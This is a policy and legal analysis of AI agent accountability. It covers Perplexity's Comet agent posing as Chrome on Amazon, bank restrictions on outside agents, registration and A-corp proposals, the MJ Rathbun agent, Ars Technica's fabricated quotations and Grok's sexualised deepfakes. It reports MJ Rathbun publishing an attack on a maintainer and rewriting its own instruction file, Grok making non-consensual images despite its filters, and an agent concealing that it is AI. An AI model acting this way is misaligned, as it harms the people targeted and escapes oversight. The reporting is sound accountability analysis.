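Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it if their losses are large enough. Amazon put its damages at well over $260,000.

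To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers and that Perplexity lacked permission to do so. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court in that case focused on permission and assumed, with little analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook's computers. Under the same assumption about Perplexity, Amazon had a strong case because it had repeatedly refused Perplexity permission.

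On 9 March 2026 Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to seek help from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the order before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

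On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because it doubted that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. When a user asks Perplexity's assistant for a kettle, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with help from the assistant, which they called "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

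The judges also worried that if using Comet against Amazon's wishes counted as unauthorised access, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might be committing a crime. American courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, which the judges saw as another reason to read the Act narrowly.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is back in the district court, which has not yet issued a final judgment, and no injunction currently stops Comet from shopping on Amazon.

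The ruling leaves much open, and Ropes & Gray note that an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently. That distinction would make sense under a law about who accesses a computer, but it has little to do with the norm, because either kind of agent could make a purchase for its customer without telling Amazon that it is an AI agent.

Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. LinkedIn did so successfully against hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

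Customers could also face contract claims. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. Such claims would be poorly targeted, because Perplexity decided how Comet identifies itself and many users probably don't know that it presents itself as Chrome.

### The banks restrict outside agents

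An agent that can move money out of a bank account could do much more damage than one that buys the wrong product. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites mostly unnamed sources in reporting that major American banks have found outside agents operating inside customers' accounts.

In most of these cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password. That still broke the rules of most banks, which require people to log in themselves. Some agents also contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the customer had not requested. Mills does not say how many incidents there were or give an example of a customer losing money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her the bank had not seen any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

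The restrictions became public over about ten days in mid-October. The table draws on Mills and on Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

| Bank | What it has restricted | Stated reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not access client accounts | Until the bank's own protective tools are ready |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits | Until it has settled who is liable for payments that an AI authorises |
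| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | To protect accounts and customer information |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms | None given publicly |
| Wells Fargo | No specific restriction reported | Among the banks trying to contain the risks |

Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* counts Wells Fargo among the banks blocking agents, but it relies on Mills, who describes only a general effort by that bank.

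Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so they can't exclude only the agents that misbehave. A customer whose agent has paid her electricity bill correctly every month still loses its help if her bank blocks all outside agents because of what other people's agents did or might do. For her, the block is a precaution, since neither she nor her agent has done any harm, though she may have broken the bank's rule against sharing a password.

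Most banks allow, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets an approved service see an account but not move money. Her agent could still warn her that a bill was due, but she would have to pay it herself, which is a small burden for most people.

The restrictions also protect a large source of cheap money for the banks. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. A $10,000 balance would earn $10 a year at that rate, compared with at least $330 in the higher-paying accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

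The banks acted a month after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, which had added to worries about money leaving deposits. The timing doesn't make their security concerns a pretext. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and it is still unsettled who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong place. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. This would remove much of the risk and still let customers move their savings. If a bank kept blocking agents after it had a reliable way to get that approval, it would more likely be protecting its cheap deposits.

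### Enforcing rules through the firms an agent needs

Amazon and the banks each set their own rules, but a government could require firms to turn away certain agents. The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson proposed something like this on 18 August 2026, in an essay that Broughel discusses.

They are concerned with "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally responsible person or institution. An agent can become untethered when its owner hides behind a shell company or when its creator dies. A court can't fine an owner it can't find, but the agent still has to buy computing power and make payments.

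Under the proposal, a legitimate agent would be registered and would hold capital that it could lose through bad conduct. Firms that deal with agents, such as cloud companies and payment processors, would be liable if they served one that was unregistered or had no capital. The firms would refuse to deal with such an agent to protect themselves, much as ports can refuse a ship that sails under no country's flag. The government would therefore never have to find the agent or its owner.

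The capital requirement is probably the weaker part of this plan. It assumes an agent will behave better to avoid losing money, but penalties did not stop Anchor in the simulated town. Refusing service doesn't depend on the agent's goals, because the agent can't run without computing power.

Broughel also suggests that the same firms could collect a small fee on each transaction. At one cent per transaction, a user whose agent made 500 transactions a year would pay $5, while one whose agent made ten million would pay $100,000. The fee would do little to prevent a single large theft, but it would discourage abuse that depends on huge volume, without anyone having to judge which transactions were abusive.

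Agents that run on private hardware, or that pay with stolen credentials or cryptocurrency, could escape all of these measures. Broughel accepts that the rules would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. He compares the rules to the identity checks banks must run on customers, which governments keep because they improve behaviour overall, even though criminals sometimes evade them.

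Registration might also help the banks. A bank that could recognise each agent and knew who was responsible for it could exclude the one that had moved money without permission and still allow the electricity customer's agent.

### Lawful users and competitors

A firm that is liable for serving the wrong agent has a strong incentive to refuse too many. Suppose a payment company earns $2 a year from each agent and would owe $1,000 for serving one with a forged registration. It would lose money on average if more than one registration in 500 were forged. If one in 400 were forged in some group of agents, the company would do better to refuse the whole group, even though 399 of every 400 agents in it were lawful.

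American regulators have already put pressure on firms in this way. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging that legitimate businesses had suffered. Broughel thinks officials went wrong in choosing their targets, and that such pressure is defensible when it is based on a public law and directed at conduct nobody defends. Requiring such a law would restrain officials, but a private firm could still refuse lawful customers out of caution or self-interest.

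Critics mainly accuse Amazon of acting out of self-interest. It demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025, four months before it tried to block Comet. It also earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can skip the sponsored products its customer would otherwise have seen. Briefly's *Comparison Shopping Is Not a (Computer) Crime* accuses Amazon of using computer crime law to block tools that steer shoppers towards competitors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mozilla and others supported Perplexity's appeal in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

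Amazon may want to protect its advertising and still be right that agents should identify themselves. Its self-interest is a stronger objection to its claim that it may then turn away any agent it likes, because a rival's agent that had done nothing wrong would have no protection. JPMorgan's plan to admit no outside agents until its own tools are ready raises a similar worry, since the bank alone decides when they are ready.

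A law could reduce the problem by requiring firms both to refuse unregistered agents and to accept registered ones, unless they could point to something a particular agent had done. Perplexity would then have much less reason to hide its agent, and Amazon would have to show that Comet had harmed a customer before shutting it out.

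## An AI agent attacks a software maintainer and its operator is unknown

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a software developer called Scott Shambaugh. Unlike Amazon, which knew which company to sue over Comet, Shambaugh had no idea who was running the agent. Two days later the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never said or written. The affair therefore includes one breach by an agent and another by a person, and the person faced far heavier consequences.

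### The attack

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The maintainers review proposed changes on the code host GitHub, where an account named MJ Rathbun submitted one meant to make matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the change.

Shambaugh explains why in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. To spare its volunteers' time, matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worth the effort, so they would have rejected the change whoever had written it.

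The agent responded on 11 February, according to AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". According to Cyber Magazine (2026), the post blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple" and claimed he was protecting his "little fiefdom".

The attack persuaded some people, so some of the public disapproval fell on its victim, Shambaugh. He informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account. He was also better prepared than most people would be, because he could tell that the author was software and not an obsessive stranger who might hurt him, and he had time to draft a reply the same day.

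### How much the agent did on its own

Shambaugh used GitHub's activity records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. The attack came eight hours into this period.

Nobody works at a steady pace for 59 hours, so software was almost certainly operating the account. But the records can't show whether the attack was the operator's idea, because an operator could have typed one angry sentence in the eighth hour and left the software running.

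Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. It later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be unusual for a troll.

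On the other hand, nobody can check the operator's story, because the private messages between operator and agent are not public. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading widely, so a person could have staged the attack for profit, though Shambaugh suspects that outsiders were profiting from the attention. Willison (2026) wrote at the time that the attack looked like something such an agent might do, but that a person could easily have prompted it. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they depend partly on an anonymous operator's account.

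### What the operator told the agent

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment". They had set it up with OpenClaw and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on scheduled reminders and kept a blog so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online.

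OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which serves much the same purpose as a system prompt. MJ Rathbun's file began: "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Another rule, "Don't be an asshole", should have prevented the attack. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

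The operator may not have written all of the agent's file. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own file, and the standard version encourages this. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added, but mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A person probably wrote the misspelled line about being a God. Someone deliberately made Anchor combative in the simulated town, whereas some of MJ Rathbun's combativeness may have been unintended.

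### Why no model provider saw everything

The operator switched between models from several providers, and each provider could see only the text sent to its own models. One company's model might have checked GitHub for replies, another's might have looked up Shambaugh, and a third's might have written the post. The work could have looked to the third company like an ordinary request for an indignant article about discrimination. The company might not have known that software would publish the article under a real person's name before anyone had read it.

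No one has publicly identified the agent's models, so critics had no particular developer to press for a change, and a ban by one provider would not have stopped the agent.

GitHub was better placed to act than any of them. The agent used GitHub's tools to propose its code, post its comments and update its blog, which was all of its known public conduct in the affair. GitHub could not see the operator's instructions, but it didn't need them to recognise a personal attack. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted to preserve a public record.

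### The apology and the shutdown

The agent published an apology before its 59-hour run ended on Friday morning, but it left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects and writing on its blog.

When the agent told its operator about the criticism, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent mentioned later guidance not to waste tokens on arguments. It also argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond "adding a system prompt note", which is wrong because an operator can switch an agent off. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

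The agent is not known to have made another attack in the days before it was shut down. The operator's message may have helped. The criticism may also have stayed in the files the agent keeps between sessions, though it would not have changed the model's weights. But the agent may not have met another refusal like Shambaugh's, and a few days is too short a time to tell why it made no further attack.

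Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported on 21 February that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to its updated profile. The operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server within ten days of the attack. This was a reliable way to stop the agent, but it may also have destroyed records that could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack.

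The operator gave a conditional apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They never explained why they had left the agent running for six days. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### Ars Technica's invented quotations

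Ars Technica published its article about the attack on the afternoon of Friday 13 February. Its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, who was working from bed with a fever, had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the tool failed because the post's mention of harassment triggered a content rule. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and quoted it as Shambaugh's own words without checking it against the blog.

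404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars removed the article the same Friday, while TheWrap puts the removal two days later. Friday is more likely, because Edwards said in his apology, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026), that he had asked his boss that day to pull the piece.

On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and Edwards took full responsibility. At the end of the month, Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards.

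| Date in 2026 | The agent's attack | The invented quotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February | The 59-hour run begins in the evening | – |
| 11 February | The agent publishes the attack | – |
| 13 February | The run ends; the agent has apologised but left the attack online | Ars publishes the article and, by most accounts, withdraws it within hours |
| 15 February | The agent's operator is still unknown | The editor and the reporter apologise |
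| About 17 February | The operator comes forward anonymously | – |
| By 21 February | The operator has shut the agent down | – |
| 27 February | – | Ars announces that its review is complete |
| 28 February | – | The reporter's staff page describes him in the past tense |

Ars corrected its mistake much faster, largely because nobody had to search for the people responsible. Shambaugh called its response an example of the system working, because the more than 1,300 people who commented on the editor's note knew whom to criticise and why.

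In correcting the error, Ars removed the whole article and its readers' comments, and some people concluded that Shambaugh's story itself was false. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it. The byline also named a second reporter, Kyle Orland, who had nothing to do with the error, according to Edwards.

In the comments on Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026), readers disagreed about whether Edwards deserved to lose his job. One called the dismissal an overreaction if this was his only such mistake. Others replied that a publication can't tolerate false quotations even once, and cited a former Ars writer who agreed. The article itself put much of the blame on media owners who push AI tools into overstretched newsrooms.

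Edwards could have prevented the error by checking a few sentences against a blog post, and he knew more than most reporters about how AI models invent things. But the penalties were badly out of proportion, since Edwards lost his job and the operator lost only an experiment. The agent had attacked Shambaugh's character, whereas the one false quotation that 404 Media reproduces is a bland remark about trust and volunteer communities. Firing Edwards also did not change ChatGPT, which had supplied the false wording.

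### Three stages of a disappearing operator

Hu and colleagues argue that penalties on operators become less effective in three stages, a process they call "principal erosion" (a principal is the person for whom an agent acts). Today, a typical agent runs through a company's service and has an identifiable operator who can bear the consequences. In the second stage, agents delegate work to other agents, and the operator still takes the blame but understands and controls less of what happens. Hu and colleagues call this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the third stage, the agent has no operator, perhaps because another agent started it or its owner abandoned it, so there is no one to penalize.

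They expect more and more agents to reach the later stages, and cite agents that already control their own cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that can pay for its own computing power doesn't need a person to keep it running.

MJ Rathbun doesn't fit neatly into any of the stages. It had an operator, but Shambaugh could not identify them. The operator also had more control than a person in a crumple zone. They could have read the post before it went online, taken it down, or stopped the agent on the first day. They knew little about what the agent was doing because they had told it not to ask. The agent's ability to rewrite the file weakened their control, but they had chosen to leave it that way.

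The three stages combine two questions that are separate in this case, whether anyone can find the operator and how much control the operator has. Penalising an operator who has little control will achieve little, even if they are easy to find. An operator who is hiding but has full control could fix the problem at once, so it is worth putting effort into finding them.

The victim of an agent's attack can't tell whether the agent has a hidden operator or none. Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh had to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether the one that attacked him was theirs. Publicity seems to have reached the operator, but it worked only because they were following the story and chose to respond. An operator who had set up the agent to hurt him could have ignored it.

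### Requiring a responsible owner

The law could make operators easier to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who observe that no system yet exists for registering and identifying AI agents. They describe how the law could make agents accountable, either by tying each one to a responsible human or by treating it as a legal person with its own assets to pay for the harm it does.

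*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) combines the two in an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. AI agents run the A-corp, and the people who own it must disclose their ownership. Like an ordinary company, it can hold money, make contracts and be sued.

An A-corp acts through a digital key. Its owner gives the key to an AI manager, which uses it to sign whatever it does on the A-corp's behalf. Anyone dealing with the A-corp can check the signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents, such as the right to spend up to $100. Those agents may exist for only a few minutes, but the A-corp and its owner remain. The law would treat every action signed with the key as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue agent.

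Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agents themselves, since an owner can't watch everything they do. If the A-corp's money pays for its agents' computing power, an agent pursuing a goal has reason to avoid damages that would use up that money. Even if some agents ignore this incentive, as Anchor might, an A-corp that keeps paying damages will eventually go bankrupt, which stops its agents, but only after its victims have been harmed.

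If such a law had applied to MJ Rathbun, GitHub might have had to check the agent's credentials before letting it contribute. Shambaugh would not necessarily have seen the owner's name, because Arbel and colleagues propose normally withholding it from the other party, but investigators could have obtained it. The owner would then have faced some of the same pressure as Edwards.

Damages would be a weaker threat, because owners of an A-corp would normally risk only the money they had put into it. Suppose that MJ Rathbun's A-corp had held $300 and a court had awarded Shambaugh $20,000. He would have collected only $300 unless the court also held the owner personally liable. Courts can already hold owners of ordinary companies liable, for example when an owner has given the company too little money or has been negligent.

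Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a reward for registering. They also argue that penalising owners deters nobody if they could not practicably have prevented the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the harm by reading one blog post, so in a case like this the courts should be quick to hold the owner liable. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law may need to go further and give owners unlimited liability.

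They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A firm can insist that any agent it does business with be registered, but Shambaugh had no say in whether the agent wrote a blog post about him. They therefore want the law to require agents that act in public to be registered, and to require businesses and platforms to check that they are.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because they would be especially useful to criminals, who could register them wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could shut badly regulated agents out of its markets and deny them computing power.

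An agent could evade the law more simply by pretending to be a person, since people would not have to register. MJ Rathbun openly identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, but heavy penalties for unregistered agents would give operators a reason to hide that their agents are AI.

Payments are harder to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator used a virtual private server and several companies' models, so at least one company probably held billing details that a court could have ordered it to disclose.

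Hu and colleagues consider the A-corp a constructive idea, but point out that it changes who is liable without making the agent itself sensitive to its reputation. They would rather restrict in advance what agents can do. They suggest, for example, tying an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new check. This would have flagged the addition of "Don't stand down" to MJ Rathbun's file, but an agent that constantly rewrites its own file would need constant checking. Requiring the operator's approval before the agent published anything about a named person would have been much easier.

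## Governments act against X and xAI over Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026 governments on three continents pressed xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. The company responsible was easy to identify, whereas Shambaugh had to search for an operator a month later. xAI develops and operates Grok and also owns the social network X, where Grok answers users through a public account. The company began restricting Grok within a week, but in March a Dutch non-profit could still use it to generate a sexualised video of a real person.

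xAI had repaired Grok much faster six months earlier. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI took its replies offline the same day. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people and to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI removed the instructions. It had little reason to wait, because the posts brought it nothing but embarrassment. The images of January 2026 also brought it a great deal of traffic.

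### 4.4 million images in nine days

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched a feature that let people on X edit photographs with Grok, according to PPC Land (2026). A user could ask Grok's account to alter a picture someone else had posted, and the account would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Interest jumped on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

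Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported these figures in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

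The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualised images. The centre included images of men and children, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

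The norm concerns consent, and neither estimate measures how many images were made without it. The centre counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include consensual ones such as Musk's joke image of himself. But both estimates leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

The centre's sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 over 11 days. With so few in the sample, sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds further error.

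Other tools could already make such pictures, but they were not attached to a social network. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed Grok's account over 24 hours and found that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

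Some victims objected directly. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a picture of herself. Others reported images to X and got no answer. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, told Nolan that X took away her paid verification after she complained in public. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. xAI could see the breach as easily as anyone, but it had an incentive not to act on it.

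### What xAI changed in January

xAI restricted Grok in four steps. The dates of the first and last come from a letter its lawyers wrote in March, which PPC Land quotes.

| Date | Change | How it worked | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Filter for sexualised images of minors | Rejects certain requests | Images of adults |
| 8 or 9 January | Image-making on X limited to paying users | Checks the user's subscription | Paying users; Grok's own app and website |
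| 14 January | Ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, plus a location block | Restricts Grok's account for all users; blocks new images of this kind on X where they are illegal | The app and website; for new images, countries where they are legal |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on nudity and on altering photographs | xAI described it only in general terms | Possibly the app, whose status the Dutch court record leaves unclear |

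The limit to paying users drew the most scorn. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service". X reasoned that it could identify subscribers who misused Grok. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details, and that identifying an offender comes too late for the victim. St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. These criticisms are fair, but Conger and colleagues found that the limit greatly reduced the number of images, so even a crude barrier can prevent a lot of harm without changing the model.

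With the restrictions of 14 January, X promised to stop Grok's account from "allowing the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January to ask how it was protecting users, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January, hours before X's new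 restrictions.

The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were the first real penalties. They stopped people in those countries from using Grok even for harmless tasks, such as getting help with an essay. The blocks did not change the model, so Grok could still alter an Indonesian woman's photograph for a user in another country.

An engineer could have switched off image editing in minutes, but X took 16 days after launching the feature to ban these edits. OpenAI took about five days to withdraw a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users.

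### Tests after the restrictions

Journalists and researchers began checking the restrictions almost at once. According to PPC Land, the *Guardian* reported on 16 January that it had made short videos of real women being stripped to bikinis and had posted them on X without any sign of moderation.

Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed 2,000 Grok users' conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. The conversations reflect what users chose to ask for, and some users may have been making legal pictures of invented adults, so the finding doesn't measure how often Grok's restrictions failed. More usefully, the study found that anyone could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, instead of X.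 When Desmarais asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, it refused and told her that such images were no longer reliably available, which shows how little a chatbot's description of its own limits can be trusted.

Nine Reuters reporters then used a series of prompts to test when Grok would still produce non-consensual sexualised images. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published by Reuters on 3 February, reports that it sometimes did so even after the reporters warned that the people shown had not consented, a warning that a person could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

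In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may predate the restrictions. But guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly, so xAI could have found at least some of the remaining gaps by reading them.

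### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, the British law that requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content and limit its spread. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop working with a service, or internet providers to block it.

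Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, explains that Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without clearing X of breaching them. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

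During the investigation, Ofcom noticed that accounts without an age check could see pornography on X in certain conditions. The fault had nothing directly to do with Grok, but it was specific and easy to fix, and X corrected it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, cited X as an early success when he appeared before MPs on 20 October. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said Ofcom's aim was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours", and that X had changed. He did not say which changes he meant, and X announced its main restrictions on Grok only two days after Ofcom opened the case. He also admitted that Ofcom had not known what Grok was doing until it investigated.

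The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so. The Commission already thought the risks "seem to have materialised". As of early December, it had not decided the case.

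Vergnolle (2026) finds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok as a possible risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

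Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the Act here, where some of the content is plainly illegal, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design. Her argument is persuasive for the images of children. But the Act regulates how a platform manages risk, so the Commission has to prove that X's precautions were inadequate, and the images alone don't prove that. X may also argue that Grok falls outside the service it had to assess. Vergnolle rejects this argument, but it could take a long time to resolve in court.

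### A Dutch court orders xAI to stop

Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, thought the regulators were too slow and went to court. It wrote to xAI and X on 4 February and won an order from the Amsterdam District Court on 26 March. In *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, Jahangir (2026) calls the order the first binding one of its kind against an AI image generator in Europe.

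The companies' assurances damaged their case. Their lawyers had categorically denied that Grok could still produce non-consensual intimate images. Offlimits showed that on 9 March, the day it received the denial, it had used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from one uploaded photograph, and Grok had not checked for consent. The companies also maintained that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, while saying that nobody could give a 100% guarantee. They admitted they had never tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so would be illegal.

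xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The court replied that xAI designed Grok and controls what it can do, so xAI was the right party to stop the images, whether or not the users were also liable. This seems correct as a matter of targeting, because punishing a user leaves Grok unchanged for the next one.

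The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and it separately covers child sexual abuse material. X may not offer Grok on its platform while the breaches continue. xAI and the two companies that run X each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day they fail to comply, up to €10 million per company. The judge observed that the companies would pay nothing if their assurances were true.

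Offlimits (2026) believes the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. That follows, but the companies could try to comply by adding such a check, which would give people outside the Netherlands no added protection.

Other cases are still open. Ireland's data protection authority opened one in February, and victims and the city of Baltimore have sued in the United States. Clubic reports that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing. The maximum Dutch penalty is much smaller, at €30 million for the three companies together.

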